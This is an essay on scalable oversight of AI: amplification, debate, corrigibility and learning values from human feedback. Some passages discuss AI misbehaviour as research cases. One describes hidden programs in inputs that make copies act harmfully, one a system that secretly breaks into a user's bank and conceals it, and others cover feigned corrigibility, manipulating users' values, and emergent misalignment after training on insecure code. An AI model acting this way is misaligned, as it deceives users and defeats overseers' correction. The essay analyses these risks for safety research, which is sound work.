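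The answer is reasonable for French, since a system can hire a translator. Dai replies that helpfulness may be just as hard to break into small pieces. To help someone, people form a picture of them from everything they know, use it to interpret the request, and weigh what the person asked for against what the person would mind. They can explain very little of this. An overseer limited to fragments would interpret requests too literally and often miss ambiguity. If the system instead learned helpfulness from people outside it, Dai's dilemma about large and small pieces would apply to those people instead of H.

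Christiano thinks that even image recognition can be split into smaller steps. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge about the contents of an image. One debater might claim that the image shows a cat because it has pointy ears. If the other disputes this, the first makes a simpler claim, for example that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. This continues until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano believes that an honest debater wins this game quite easily. Amplification could then classify the image by working up the same tree of claims from the pixels, without any copy seeing a cat.

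Dai thinks this works only when the overseer can state how the categories differ. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two similar-looking people without being able to say how, so an honest debater would have no simpler claims to offer.

A 2018 OpenAI test had the same inspiration but did not settle this point. Two debaters took turns revealing a total of six pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was an image classifier already trained to recognise digits from six pixels, so it had the tacit knowledge in question and could apply it to all six pixels together. Its view was also wider than the one Christiano considers safe, since there are about 3 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose six pixels from a 28 by 28 image, even ignoring brightness.

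### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Even if no overseer ever reads an attack, the group can still do something that none of its members would. Christiano gives an example in which each step looks innocent. One copy answers the question "What does the user want?" with a description of the user's values. Another answers the question "What behavior is best according to those values?" The system is now pursuing a fixed and probably inaccurate description as hard as it can, and by that description, letting the user correct it could count as undesirable. He would rather have the copy ask what it should do given that the description is only its best guess, which leaves room for checking with the user. But an overseer has to know the difference between the two questions, and good sense alone is not enough. Christiano considers it an open theoretical problem to say which kinds of optimisation are dangerous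 in this way.

Eric Langlois argues that the system might run a program hidden in its input. A group of copies that can follow references and simple instructions can probably carry out any computation, given enough steps. Programmers have found this ability in many systems that weren't designed to have it. An input could therefore describe a harmful program, and the copies would execute it one harmless-looking instruction at a time.

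Langlois adds, crediting Saunders, that the narrow view might make such inputs harder to notice. A person who read the whole message might ask why a letter about a flat contained a computer program, but a copy that sees "if 1, go to [b]" has no reason to be suspicious. This considerably weakens the case for narrowing, which reduces the risk to each overseer but may make the group less able to recognise an attack on itself.

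### People working in fragments

Ought tested how well people solve problems through short contributions. From September to November 2018, it had 103 programmers work in relay on 40 mathematical puzzles. Each programmer had ten minutes with a puzzle, then passed the notes and code to someone who had never seen it. The relays solved four of the 40 puzzles. They spent an average of 72 minutes on each puzzle, while one person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Many relays therefore had about as much total time as one person would have needed.

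Some players spent their whole turn reading what others had left. Players made the most progress when a predecessor had set out a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One puzzle went through 41 people without a solution, probably because of a mistake in a single line of code. To find the mistake, a player had to understand both the puzzle and the program, and ten minutes was too short for that.

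The relay was exploratory. Its players were inexperienced, few of them worked on each puzzle, and there was no controlled comparison with people working alone. The players had limited time but could read everything their predecessors had written, so the experiment is better evidence about short-lived high-bandwidth overseers than about low-bandwidth ones.

Ought's later trials with film reviews, in which each participant judged one step of an argument, come closer to the narrow view. Ought (2020) collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments. Participants got 55% right when they saw only the main claim, 65% when they also saw supporting and opposing quotations, and 69% with an extra layer of intermediate claims. These figures are biased upward because Ought chose the rules for combining judgements after seeing the data, separately for each condition. Three other rules gave between 55% and 67%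 for the most detailed arguments. Ought says the results do not show whether the extra layer helped.

The mistakes are more informative than the averages. In one case, participants judged whether a film was about high-school activists. They saw quotations from a review that called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which made the claim look likely. The full review made clear that the characters were adults, but the evidence was spread over several thousand characters of text, and no short quotation could contain it.

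Another review listed the small cruelties that a woman named Ruth puts up with until she snaps. The reviewer didn't say in any one sentence that the film was good, but the paragraph as a whole was clearly favourable. Under one rule for combining judgements, participants rejected 12 true claims, and Ought attributes six of these errors partly to ambiguous or indirect evidence like this. Participants made these errors even though they could see up to 400 characters of quotation at a time (about 70 words), far more than a low-bandwidth overseer could.

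Wentworth cites Ought's experience to support a more general argument. He was responding to a proposal in which simulated copies of a researcher, each running for three months, would together do what one copy could do in six. He points out that some computations have to happen in sequence, and that adding workers in parallel speeds these up only if the number of workers grows exponentially. If the copies work one after another, each has to pass its progress to the next through a narrow channel. Suppose the right next step depends on which of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states of understanding the first copy has reached. If it can leave its successor only 100 bits, at least 900 bits of that understanding are lost.

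Meta-execution partly avoids this limit, because a copy can pass on a large structure without reading it. Wentworth anticipates this approach and objects that a group of copies could compute anything even if each one only imitated a single logic gate, but the safety of each gate would be no evidence that the whole circuit is safe.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had expected the relay to go badly, but argued in an earlier exchange that human teams are a poor guide to teams of AI copies. Copies of one model can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and then all use it, whereas every new person in a human team has to learn it. Wentworth accepted this difference but thought anyone relying on it should test it. Sharing a method this way would help most with organising notes and choosing the next step, which is where the relay players struggled, and less with Ruth's film, where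 participants struggled because nobody had shown them the paragraph.

### What the narrow view costs

The more H's values depend on combinations of facts, the more of them a narrow view removes. Suppose H judges a flat by ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the street is quiet. If H's opinion is a sum of ten separate weights, overseers who see one fact at a time can convey all of it. If pairs of facts also matter, for instance because quiet is worth more when a child's bedroom faces the street, there are 45 more weights, and an overseer has to see both facts in a pair to supply its weight. If every combination can matter, there are 1,023 weights in all, and overseers who see at most two facts at a time can supply 55 of them.

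H can get around this limit by stating a rule. "Quiet matters more if a child sleeps at the front" is short enough to write down, and copies can apply it without seeing the flat. A system made of many such rules could represent very complicated values. The main loss is the judgements for which H has no rule, as when H walks through a flat that looks fine on paper and knows that the family would be unhappy there.

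Developers could let overseers see more and look for other forms of protection. Saunders suggests that high-bandwidth oversight might be enough for limited tasks and a limited time, while researchers work on something more secure. He also reports that Christiano thinks it may be possible to secure the final system by training it for the worst case, even if its overseer remains vulnerable. Neither option removes the trade-off, because a narrower view protects the overseer but also takes away the tacit judgement in which much of a person's values may lie. For example, an estate agent who puts fresh flowers in the hall and bakes bread before a viewing is trying to influence the same overall impression that H uses to judge whether the family would be happy. An overseer who reads only "two bedrooms" cannot be swayed by the flowers and bread, but cannot report that impression either.

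## Must feedback carry human values in full?

An overseer who reads only fragments cannot pass on everything a person cares about, and even one who reads everything conveys little with each judgement. These limits are fatal only if later systems have to get all of a person's values from the feedback. They may need less from it, because a system that accepts correction can ask about values later, a model trained on human writing may already represent them, and the values may have fewer independent parts than people assume.

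### Learning to accept correction

Christiano argues that early systems do not have to learn human values at all. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) uses "corrigible" broadly, for a system that helps its operators find out whether they built the right system, correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it does, clarify their preferences and keep control of their resources. A[1] would learn this disposition from H. A later system that understands people much better would then find out what its users value, partly by asking them.

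Christiano thinks the disposition takes little information to learn. A system doesn't need an accurate model of H to predict that H wants it to switch off when H presses the off button, or that H objects to lies. Predicting how H would weigh 150 euros against the children's journey is much harder. He also thinks judging whether a plan would mislead someone is easier than devising a misleading plan. A system clever enough to consider an action because it would deceive H should therefore be able to predict that H would object, and more capable successors should predict this better.

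The system's motive for accepting correction also matters. Christiano has in mind a system that acts on H's short-term preferences, including the preference that it turn off when H tells it to. He contrasts this with a system that has its own long-term goals, modelled on H's, and accepts correction only as a means to them. If those goals differed even slightly from H's, the system and H would become opponents, and the system would lose its reason for accepting correction.

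Christiano also claims that errors in corrigibility tend to correct themselves. A system normally prefers successors that share its own preferences, so a distorted copy of H's values would persist or drift further. A corrigible system prefers successors that share H's preferences. It may understand these only roughly, but it can predict that H would want it to understand them better. Christiano therefore describes corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction", in which a system with small errors moves back towards acceptable results.

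This could help a lot in the earlier example, where a 2% rise in every round raised H's figure for an hour of the children's time from 5 euros to 36. If each system also checked its figure with H and removed half of the gap between that figure and H's 5 euros, the figure would settle at about 5.10 euros. If each system removed only a tenth of the gap, it would settle at about 6.10 euros. But if the systems removed less than about 2% of the gap per round, the figure would grow without limit.

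This example assumes that the habit of checking survives every distillation. Christiano accepts this condition, since he expects a system to manage its own drift only while the drift doesn't disrupt corrigibility itself. He grants that some small changes to a mind would push it out of the basin, and that learned corrigibility could fail on unusual inputs and so needs separate methods to make it reliable. He gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

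Yudkowsky worries that a system could seem corrigible while it is less capable than people, then behave in extreme ways once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the principle of corrigibility. Christiano expects corrigibility to influence how the system reasons, so the system would never treat it as a principle to reconsider. Which of them is right depends on how training shapes a system's reasoning, and nobody can yet predict that with much confidence.

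Designers might be able to build in part of the disposition without teaching it through feedback. *Corrigibility Transformation* notes that earlier work does not specify any goal that is both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. It proposes a way to make nearly any goal corrigible without losing performance, using predictions of the reward a system would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up. The resulting system accepts changes that people request through designated channels. This behavior is narrower than what Christiano wants and would not by itself protect against someone who had stolen H's password and used H's account.

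### What an early system would get wrong

Wei Dai doubted that an overseer limited to fragments could convey even helpfulness. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, he and Christiano found that they had been using "corrigibility" differently. Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI system to make some money. The system secretly hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know that the user considers this wrong.

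Christiano considers this a failure of competence. He would call it a failure of corrigibility if the system had hidden the break-in because it expected the user to correct it, or if it had weakened the usual ways of informing people and getting their feedback. He wants early systems to avoid such evasion reliably and to get better at understanding users as amplification proceeds. He is not optimistic about finding an initial system that already understands users well. Dai added a note about the difference in meaning to his post, which Christiano called a "reasonable but not decisive" objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

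Corrigibility in Christiano's narrower sense should take little information to convey. But a system that robs banks is not very useful, even if it never tries to evade correction. Dai concludes that a system much worse than people at understanding its user would have to either refuse most requests or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano replies that such a system would not necessarily be more dangerous than a human assistant, because the danger depends on many things besides understanding the user.

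Correction also comes too late for some mistakes. The commenter zhukeepa argues that a system must at least recognise which of its actions the user would consider momentous, so that it can ask first. He thinks this requires the system to share much of the user's way of seeing the world. He compares relying on a system without that shared view to a founder handing a company to a manager who has more business experience but none of the founder's taste, which often ends badly.

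Christiano thinks simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources would identify most of the decisions a system should ask about. It takes little philosophical skill to notice that an agreement would bind all of one's future actions, even if it takes a great deal to know which such agreements are good. This seems right for large, obvious commitments such as buying a flat, but less convincing for Armstrong's pigeon. Running over a bird is irreversible, but so are thousands of trivial things a car does in a day, so the system would stop to ask only if it already knew why the last male passenger pigeon matters.

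### Can a system keep people in control without knowing their values?

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) argues that corrigibility in any strong sense requires the knowledge of human values it was supposed to make unnecessary. He imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photo albums but won't have time to look through them all. The valet would manipulate the decision by putting the best pictures of one grandnephew on top. He should instead choose a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to base the decision on.

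Now suppose the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows he also values flattery. Should the valet choose photos that show flattery too, or coax the billionaire into admitting that it matters to him? If the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers it, which version of him should be in control? He might also want to leave the money to a good charity but have only a vague idea of what makes one good. Then almost anything the valet tells him will shape what he comes to value.

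Armstrong thinks an AI system could learn from examples to avoid threats, tricks and slanted information. But if it could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant hour's conversation, no list of forbidden methods would keep people in control. The only remaining test would be whether people ended up valuing what they should have, and the system would need to know their true values to apply it. A system that knew those values could pursue them directly, so corrigibility would add little. He still thinks weaker versions of corrigibility are useful as "training wheels" while people use AI systems as advisers.

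In the comments under *The limits of corrigibility*, Christiano proposes judging a system by what it is trying to do. A user can ask what the system wants to achieve in a conversation. If it says it wants the user to believe X, the user can object, and a corrigible system will change its behaviour. A false answer is likely to conflict with the system's answers to related questions unless it invents an elaborate set of lies. Christiano hopes that repeated tests like this would clearly separate systems that behave corrigibly from those that work hard to deceive. Armstrong replied that true answers can also mislead. For example, a valet who is manipulating a billionaire could truthfully say that he wants the billionaire to write the best will he can.

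Dai raised a case without deceit. A system might openly offer to discuss whether the user should value X, present the arguments as clearly as it can, and answer every question honestly. If it overrates certain kinds of moral argument, it may still convince the user of something wrong, and it then serves the user's new values. A basin of attraction centred on what the user currently wants will move when the system changes those wants.

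Christiano accepts that the basin moves. He aims for a system that influences people's values only in ways they want. He considers it plausible that compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and other social changes of recent centuries have had a larger unendorsed effect on values than AI will. Dai answers that many people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the system's own tendencies would largely determine the outcome.

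In the 5-euro example, this happens when H's own figure changes. Suppose the copies' summaries keep stressing how quickly children grow up, and H comes to value an hour of their time at 8 euros. A system that checks its figure with H will find no gap to correct. A record of H's first decisions would show the change, but not whether H had learned something or the summaries had misled H.

Armstrong's claim that corrigibility adds little once a system knows human values is less persuasive. Christiano points out that a system effectively pursuing someone's long-term values would probably take control away from that person in the short term, for example to expand faster or to keep them safe. This would be acceptable only if the system had the values right. People could not be sure of that in advance, and corrigibility would let them intervene if the system was wrong. Armstrong's argument is stronger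 against the idea that teaching corrigibility always takes little feedback. A weak system may leave people in control simply by avoiding lies and threats, but the more persuasive a system becomes, the more it has to know about people's values to do so.

### Choosing among values a model already represents

Selecting a set of values takes much less information than describing one. In the earlier example with 2²⁰ possible value systems, 20 bits are enough to pick out the right one. At about 0.28 bits per comparison, this takes at least 72 comparisons, however complicated each value system is, just as a diner can order an elaborate dish by its number on the menu.

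The amount of feedback needed depends on the learner's prior. If the prior gives the right values a probability of p, identifying them takes about −log₂ p bits. A prior probability of one in eight means 3 bits, or at least 11 comparisons, while one in a million means about 20 bits. If the prior gives the right values zero probability, no amount of feedback can select them, and the learner will settle on other values that fit its data.

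Pre-training on human writing could supply the possible values that feedback then selects among. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike described an extreme version of this hope, in which developers would train a model on some human feedback and hope for the best. This might work if the model grasped human values from a few preferences. Leike had been sceptical but thought researchers should run the experiment.

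### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Since nobody had a superhuman system for people to supervise, they let a small model supervise a larger one. Leike describes the procedure:

1. Train the small model on half of the data, using correct labels.
2. Let it label the other half, mistakes included.
3. Train the large model on those labels.
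4. Compare the large model with the small one, and with an identical large model trained on correct labels.

For example, suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 90% when trained on correct labels and 80% when trained on the small model's labels. Weak supervision has then recovered two thirds of the difference between 60% and 90%.

On a range of language tasks, the student outperformed its teacher, even when the student's pre-training had used about 10,000 times as much computation as the teacher's. The student's extra accuracy comes from its pre-training, so this doesn't violate the data processing inequality. Labels that are right most of the time can identify a concept the student already has, and the student can then apply that concept better than its teacher.

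The results were much worse for reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Leike reports that the curves were mostly flat, so the student hardly improved on its teacher. This is discouraging for the idea that feedback only has to select values, because preferences are closer to values than the other language tasks. Leike took it as some evidence that ordinary human feedback will stop working well once models are more capable than the people judging them. He also said that this is reasoning by analogy, because people differ from small models.

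Later theory explains why prior knowledge can save so much data. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a simplified student network that has to learn a reward depending on one direction in a space of d dimensions. Pre-training has already narrowed the search to a smaller region of s dimensions, but the student still has to find the direction within it. The paper proves that the student can do this with about s^(3/2) examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, however large d is. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner without this prior knowledge would need on the order of 10,000, even with the best possible method.

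The proof also assumes that the teacher is already nearly right about the task, and it does not guarantee that the student's error will be lower than the teacher's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly finds, through theory and experiments, that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective, and that too much training makes the strong model copy the weak model's mistakes. So a good prior can make up for H's scattered mistakes, but the student may learn H's consistent mistakes as part of the concept.

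### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a small, specialised change in training can alter a model's behaviour broadly. After they trained language models to write insecure code, the models also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Examples of insecure code contain almost no information about how to answer a question on medicine or history, so the breadth of the change must come mostly from associations the model had already learned.

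In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found further signs that the prior matters. The models' internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned their answers to that question would be afterwards. The narrow training also shifted the models' internal activity in partly similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated test questions. Changing the learning schedule did not produce strong runs that fitted the narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

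If a narrow set of bad examples can select a broadly bad disposition, a narrow set of good examples might select a broadly good one. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calls this possibility "emergent alignment". It would help H greatly, because feedback about flats might then also improve a system's behaviour in city planning.

But the same mechanism makes flaws in feedback more dangerous. Rewarding confident answers that H did not check might teach a system that overclaiming is acceptable in general. Zhang and colleagues point out that misalignment after narrow training varies across test questions. A good disposition might be similarly uneven, so good behaviour on most questions would be weak evidence of good behaviour on the rest.

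### Knowing values and acting on them

A model can represent human values without acting on them. A letting agent who understands what a family cares about can use this to find them a good flat or to talk them into a bad one. A language model learns about honest advisers, flatterers and swindlers during pre-training, because people write about all of them.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) suggests that the same separation exists in people. On this account, human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language, and a separate process, involving more basic reward signals, links them to behaviour. The essay describes itself as speculative and almost certainly wrong in many details. If the general picture is right, pre-training corresponds to learning the concepts, and feedback still has to link them to behaviour.

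Choosing among goals that a model already represents might take very little information. If the model represented only two candidates, "give the family what it values" and "get the family's approval", one bit would be enough. But feedback supplies that bit only if it includes cases where the two goals lead to different behaviour and H can tell which is which. Prior knowledge reduces how many bits feedback must carry, but it doesn't ensure that feedback contains the bits needed to choose between the goals.

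### How many dimensions do values have?

Feedback would also need to convey less if human values were simpler than they look. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a LessWrong post, argues that people's values are learnable only because evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of channels. This bottleneck is inside the person, and it helps the learner because there is less to infer when a few signals drive behaviour. The author suggests that this compression could be why human values are inconsistent, and describes the argument as right in direction but uncertain in its numbers.

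To estimate the benefit, the post uses a result by Abbeel and Ng about learning from an expert's demonstrations. The learner assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k features of each situation, such as rent, quiet and journey time. It doesn't have to find the weights. If it matches the expert's average score on every feature, it will do about as well as the expert whatever the weights are. It therefore only needs enough demonstrations to estimate k averages accurately. Abbeel and Ng show that m demonstrations suffice if

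m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k / δ).

Here ε is the acceptable loss, δ is the probability of failure, and γ is a discount factor that determines how far ahead the task extends. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, as in the post, the formula gives:

| Length of task | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| About 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 120 million | 21 billion |

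The author concludes that "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion samples, and that a low dimension could cut the number of samples by a factor of about 200. The formula gives 177 in both rows.

The bound does not support the first half of this conclusion, because it gives a number of demonstrations that is sufficient, not the number necessary. It must hold for any expert and any task of the given length, however erratic the data, so a particular learner may need far fewer. The ratio of 177 compares two guarantees and may differ from the real saving.

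Counting bits gives a rough minimum for the number of comparisons needed. Suppose each weight can take about a thousand equally likely values, which is 10 bits per weight. Ten weights then hold 100 bits, and a learner that already knows the features needs at least 360 comparisons at 0.28 bits each. A thousand weights hold 10,000 bits and need at least 36,000 comparisons, slightly fewer than the 40,476 in the open dataset described earlier. The true requirement could be much higher than 36,000 and still be far below 21 billion, so complex values may be learnable.

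The author cites a study as evidence that the dimension is low. In it, four components of a model's internal activity, which accounted for about 15% of the total variance, reproduced nearly all the effect of preference training. A commenter adds that researchers can often control emergent misalignment through one or a few directions inside a model.

Another commenter objects that a direction doesn't describe a concept to a learner that lacks it. A model may also have a single direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one 16-bit number, because the number means something only to a model that already knows about elephants. A direction for goodness likewise depends on everything the model has learned about goodness, so its length in bits doesn't show how much data a new learner would need.

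The first commenter largely accepted this and suggested an upper limit instead. A model with 8 billion parameters fits into 8 gigabytes, so its concept of goodness cannot take up more than that, and the same space must hold everything else the model has learned. This limit is high, at more than 200,000 times the 35 kilobytes in a million comparisons. Low dimension therefore helps mainly a learner that already has the relevant concepts, because feedback then has to supply only a few weights. The untrained A[0] of the original scheme would have to learn the concepts as well.

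Another argument for simple values is that the human genome is too small to specify complex ones. As a question under *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* summarises it, the parts of human values that people don't learn from their surroundings can be no more complex than tens or hundreds of crude detectors, such as one for faces. This limit doesn't apply to the parts that people do learn. As a commenter on the LessWrong post points out, a simple reward function can still produce complicated values in a brain that learns from a lifetime of complicated experience.

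The LessWrong post proposes a test. If values have about ten dimensions, a model's ability to predict someone's choices should improve quickly and then level off after about 150 comparisons. A clear levelling-off would show that a few dimensions explain most choices, but the test could easily miss values that rarely matter. If wheelchair access decides one choice in a thousand, a model that ignores it loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, which is too little for the test to detect. The model will still recommend a third-floor flat without a lift to someone who cannot climb stairs.

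## Does richer feedback carry more?

A learner that sees only which flats people choose might have to watch thousands of choices before finding out that someone cannot climb stairs, which the person could say in one sentence. Developers could therefore widen the channel from H to the learner by asking H for more than a verdict. But a longer message takes more of H's time and does not always reveal more about H's values.

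### One answer, eight forms of feedback

Suppose A[n] advises a family: "Take the first flat. It costs 150 euros a month less, and the longer journey to school is a minor inconvenience." H compares this answer with one that recommends the second flat and prefers the second answer, mainly because lorries pass the first flat at night, which neither answer mentions.

| Form | What H provides | What a learner could infer |
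|---|---|---|
| Comparison | "The other answer is better." | H prefers the second flat, or just the other answer's tone |
| Strength of preference | "I would pay 80 euros to get the other answer instead." | This mistake matters far more than a clumsy sentence |
| Mark on a passage | Underlines "a minor inconvenience" | The answer misjudged the journey |
| Edit | Changes "first" to "second" and "a minor inconvenience" to "twenty-five minutes a day" | Which words would have satisfied H |
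| Critique | "You left out the lorries at night." | Noise matters too |
| Reason | "The children need their sleep more than we need 150 euros." | A flat above a bar would be just as bad |
| Judgement of the reasoning | "Find out what the street is like at night before you compare rents." | How to approach the next pair of flats |
| Written principle | "Put the children's health before savings, as long as we can pay the rent." | How to decide questions that have nothing to do with flats |

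A comparison can give information only about the differences between two answers, and H can underline only words that are already there. If the answers don't mention the lorries, H needs at least an edit or a critique to bring them up. Reasons and principles apply to more situations but leave the learner more to interpret. For example, a learner given the principle of putting the children's health first has to decide whether paying for swimming lessons counts.

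### How much better is the better answer?

Suppose a developer has to choose between two versions of a system. Version A warns a wheelchair user that a building has no lift, and version B omits this warning. Version B's answers to two other questions are worded slightly better. *Ordinal* feedback records only which answer is better, so version B gets two wins and version A gets one.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can always find the version someone prefers from comparisons of single answers. Two families might both prefer version A's answer about the lift and version B's wording elsewhere, and so give identical feedback. But one family needs the lift and prefers version A overall, while the other doesn't and prefers version B. Any method would pick the same version for both families and be wrong about one of them. More comparisons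 of single answers would not help, because the families agree on all of them.

In theory, how often people choose one answer over another can show how strongly they prefer it, as Skalse and colleagues found for one pattern of human error. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that this works in practice. People nearly always choose a correctly spelled answer over the same answer with an obvious misspelling, and safe medical advice over dangerous advice, so the frequencies would make the two improvements look equally important.

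Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. This is *cardinal* feedback, in which an improvement worth 5 euros counts as much as five improvements worth 1 euro each. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements from five annotators. In one test, annotators judged two versions of a system that differed on only three questions, and said which version they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred version in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on the choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred version 92% of the time, and training on the choices did so 33% of the time.

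Ordinal feedback therefore picked the right version most of the time, even though the theorem shows it can fail. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a full language model on the amounts, it gave the preferred answer about as often as a model trained on choices (51.6% against 51.1%). The gap grew to 56.7% against 52.8% when they weighted each question by what annotators would pay. The model trained on amounts did worse on matters of style. Using the amounts seems to have shifted training effort to the questions people cared about, which is what one would want for the family that needs the lift.

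But the payments were hypothetical, and people often overstate what they would pay. The method also assumes that a euro means the same to a person whatever the question is about. H may find it hard to put a price on the children's sleep, and might give a different figure next week.

### Marks and edits

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tested highlights combined with reasons. Annotators read two long answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, and chose reasons from a list. On average, they disliked nearly five passages per answer. The model that had written the answers then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each new version was treated as preferred to the one before it, so one annotated answer produced several comparisons, each focused on a passage the annotator had disliked.

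Four people then compared the trained models' answers to 40 new questions. The model trained on these corrections had an Elo rating of 1,634, and a model trained on ordinary comparisons had a rating of 1,465. This gap means that people would prefer the first model's answer about 73% of the time, though the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 81%. A model trained only on the first and last version of each answer had a rating of 1,612, so the steps in between added little.

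The annotators agreed moderately on which answer was better, but hardly at all on which exact passages to mark or why. CH-Wang and colleagues treat this disagreement as extra information about how people's preferences vary, since the annotators weren't asked to mark every fault. They may be right, but the annotators could also have marked whatever they happened to notice. If H marked the same answer again a week later, the overlap between the two sets of marks would help distinguish these explanations.

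An edit combines several kinds of feedback. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats edits as preferences, supervision and rewards. If H changes an answer, H presumably prefers the new version, which is also an example to copy, and the amount of change roughly indicates how bad the original was. But H can change "first flat" to "second flat" without mentioning the lorries. The learner then knows what H wanted it to write but has to guess why.

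Edits also reflect the editor's own values, which is a problem when one person edits on behalf of another. In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group of annotators wrote critiques and another group edited the answers to match. Early on, many editors ignored the critiques and changed what they themselves disliked. Wang and colleagues had such edits redone and used the bad ones to train a model to distinguish good edits from bad ones.

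### Turning a critique into training

A learner cannot directly copy a critique, because "you left out the lorries" is not itself a good answer about flats. Someone or something has to work out what a better answer would look like. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, let a second model do this:

1. The learner writes a computer program that fails its tests.
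2. A person explains in a sentence or two what is wrong.
3. The second model rewrites the program to follow the explanation.
4. The learner trains on the rewritten programs that pass the tests.

In one example, the program should add up every other number in a list but adds up all of them, and the person points this out. The learner trained in this way solved 36% of new problems at the first attempt, compared with 26% without any training and 22% after training on correct programs that came with the problems. It also did better than a model trained on programs that people had repaired by hand. A short explanation was therefore more useful here than a finished example, even though the example contains more bits. But the tests in step 4 removed every rewrite based on a misunderstanding of the explanation, and no such test exists for advice about flats.

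Later methods don't use the second model. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) show the learner its feedback and have it evaluate its first attempt again, word by word. Suppose a user asks for a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and then responds to the model's attempt with "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigns a lower probability to the part of its program that included n and about the same probability as before to the rest. Training then mainly changes the probability of that part, whereas a plain "wrong" would have lowered the probability of the whole program.

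On competitive programming problems, where the feedback was mostly error messages and failed tests, this method reached 48.8% accuracy. A standard method that learned only from whether each attempt was right or wrong reached 41.2%, and the new method reached that level with a quarter as many attempts. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the word-by-word corrections into a single score per attempt, the new method still beat the standard one, so part of the gain came from the content of the feedback and not just from applying it to specific words.

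In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give on its first attempt the answer it would give after a critique. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the critique. On logic puzzles about who is lying, the two methods reached 80% and 88%, while training on right or wrong alone reached 37%. On a standard set of mathematics problems, they reached only 55% and 57%, compared with 53%. The first method did worse when Song and colleagues replaced the critiques with "Your previous answer was incorrect" or "correct", so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was a language model with 235 billion parameters, and the learner had 8 billion. Some of the improvement may have come from knowledge that the larger model passed on, and H will not always know more than A[n].

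Critiques from real people have given less clear results. Wang and colleagues had more than 7,000 annotators critique over 81,000 answers. They trained one model to write critiques, a second to edit answers using critiques, and a third on the same edits without critiques. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests where a language model scores the answers, the editor with critiques got 86.4 and the one without got 84.5, each with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. On an easier test, the editor without critiques did better, by 67.4 to 64.4. In both tests the critiques came from the model trained to imitate human critics, so the result is better evidence about imitated critiques than about new ones written by people.

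Users also give feedback in ordinary conversations, where they often reply that an answer was wrong or not what they meant. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such replies to rewrite bad answers for training. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) had a model use the replies to re-evaluate its own answers, much as Hübotter and colleagues did with error messages. Both papers report better instruction-following.

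*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured more directly what feedback adds. The researchers planted errors in good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect, and asked models to improve the answers with and without feedback on the error. A small model fixed 78% of the errors with feedback and 43% without it. A large model fixed 96% with feedback and 86% without it. Feedback therefore adds less as the learner gets better at finding its own mistakes. This should apply more to swapped causes than to the lorries, which a more capable model still could not know about unless somebody told it.

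Researchers often filter feedback in ways that would remove what H wants to convey. Don-Yehiya and colleagues dropped about half of the feedback in real conversations because it applied only to that user, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Wang and colleagues kept the three critics whose overall ratings agreed most, because in their experience outliers were usually mistaken. Both choices make sense for a general-purpose assistant, but the second could also drop the only critic who objects that a building has no lift.

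### Written principles

A principle applies to cases that H never sees, so a few sentences can be used to generate any amount of training data. Anthropic introduced this way of training on principles in 2022 as Constitutional AI. The model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle, rewrites it and trains on the result. It then picks the answer in each pair that better fits a principle, and these choices replace human comparisons in the next stage of training. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives reasons as well as rules, which should help a model with cases that no rule mentions.

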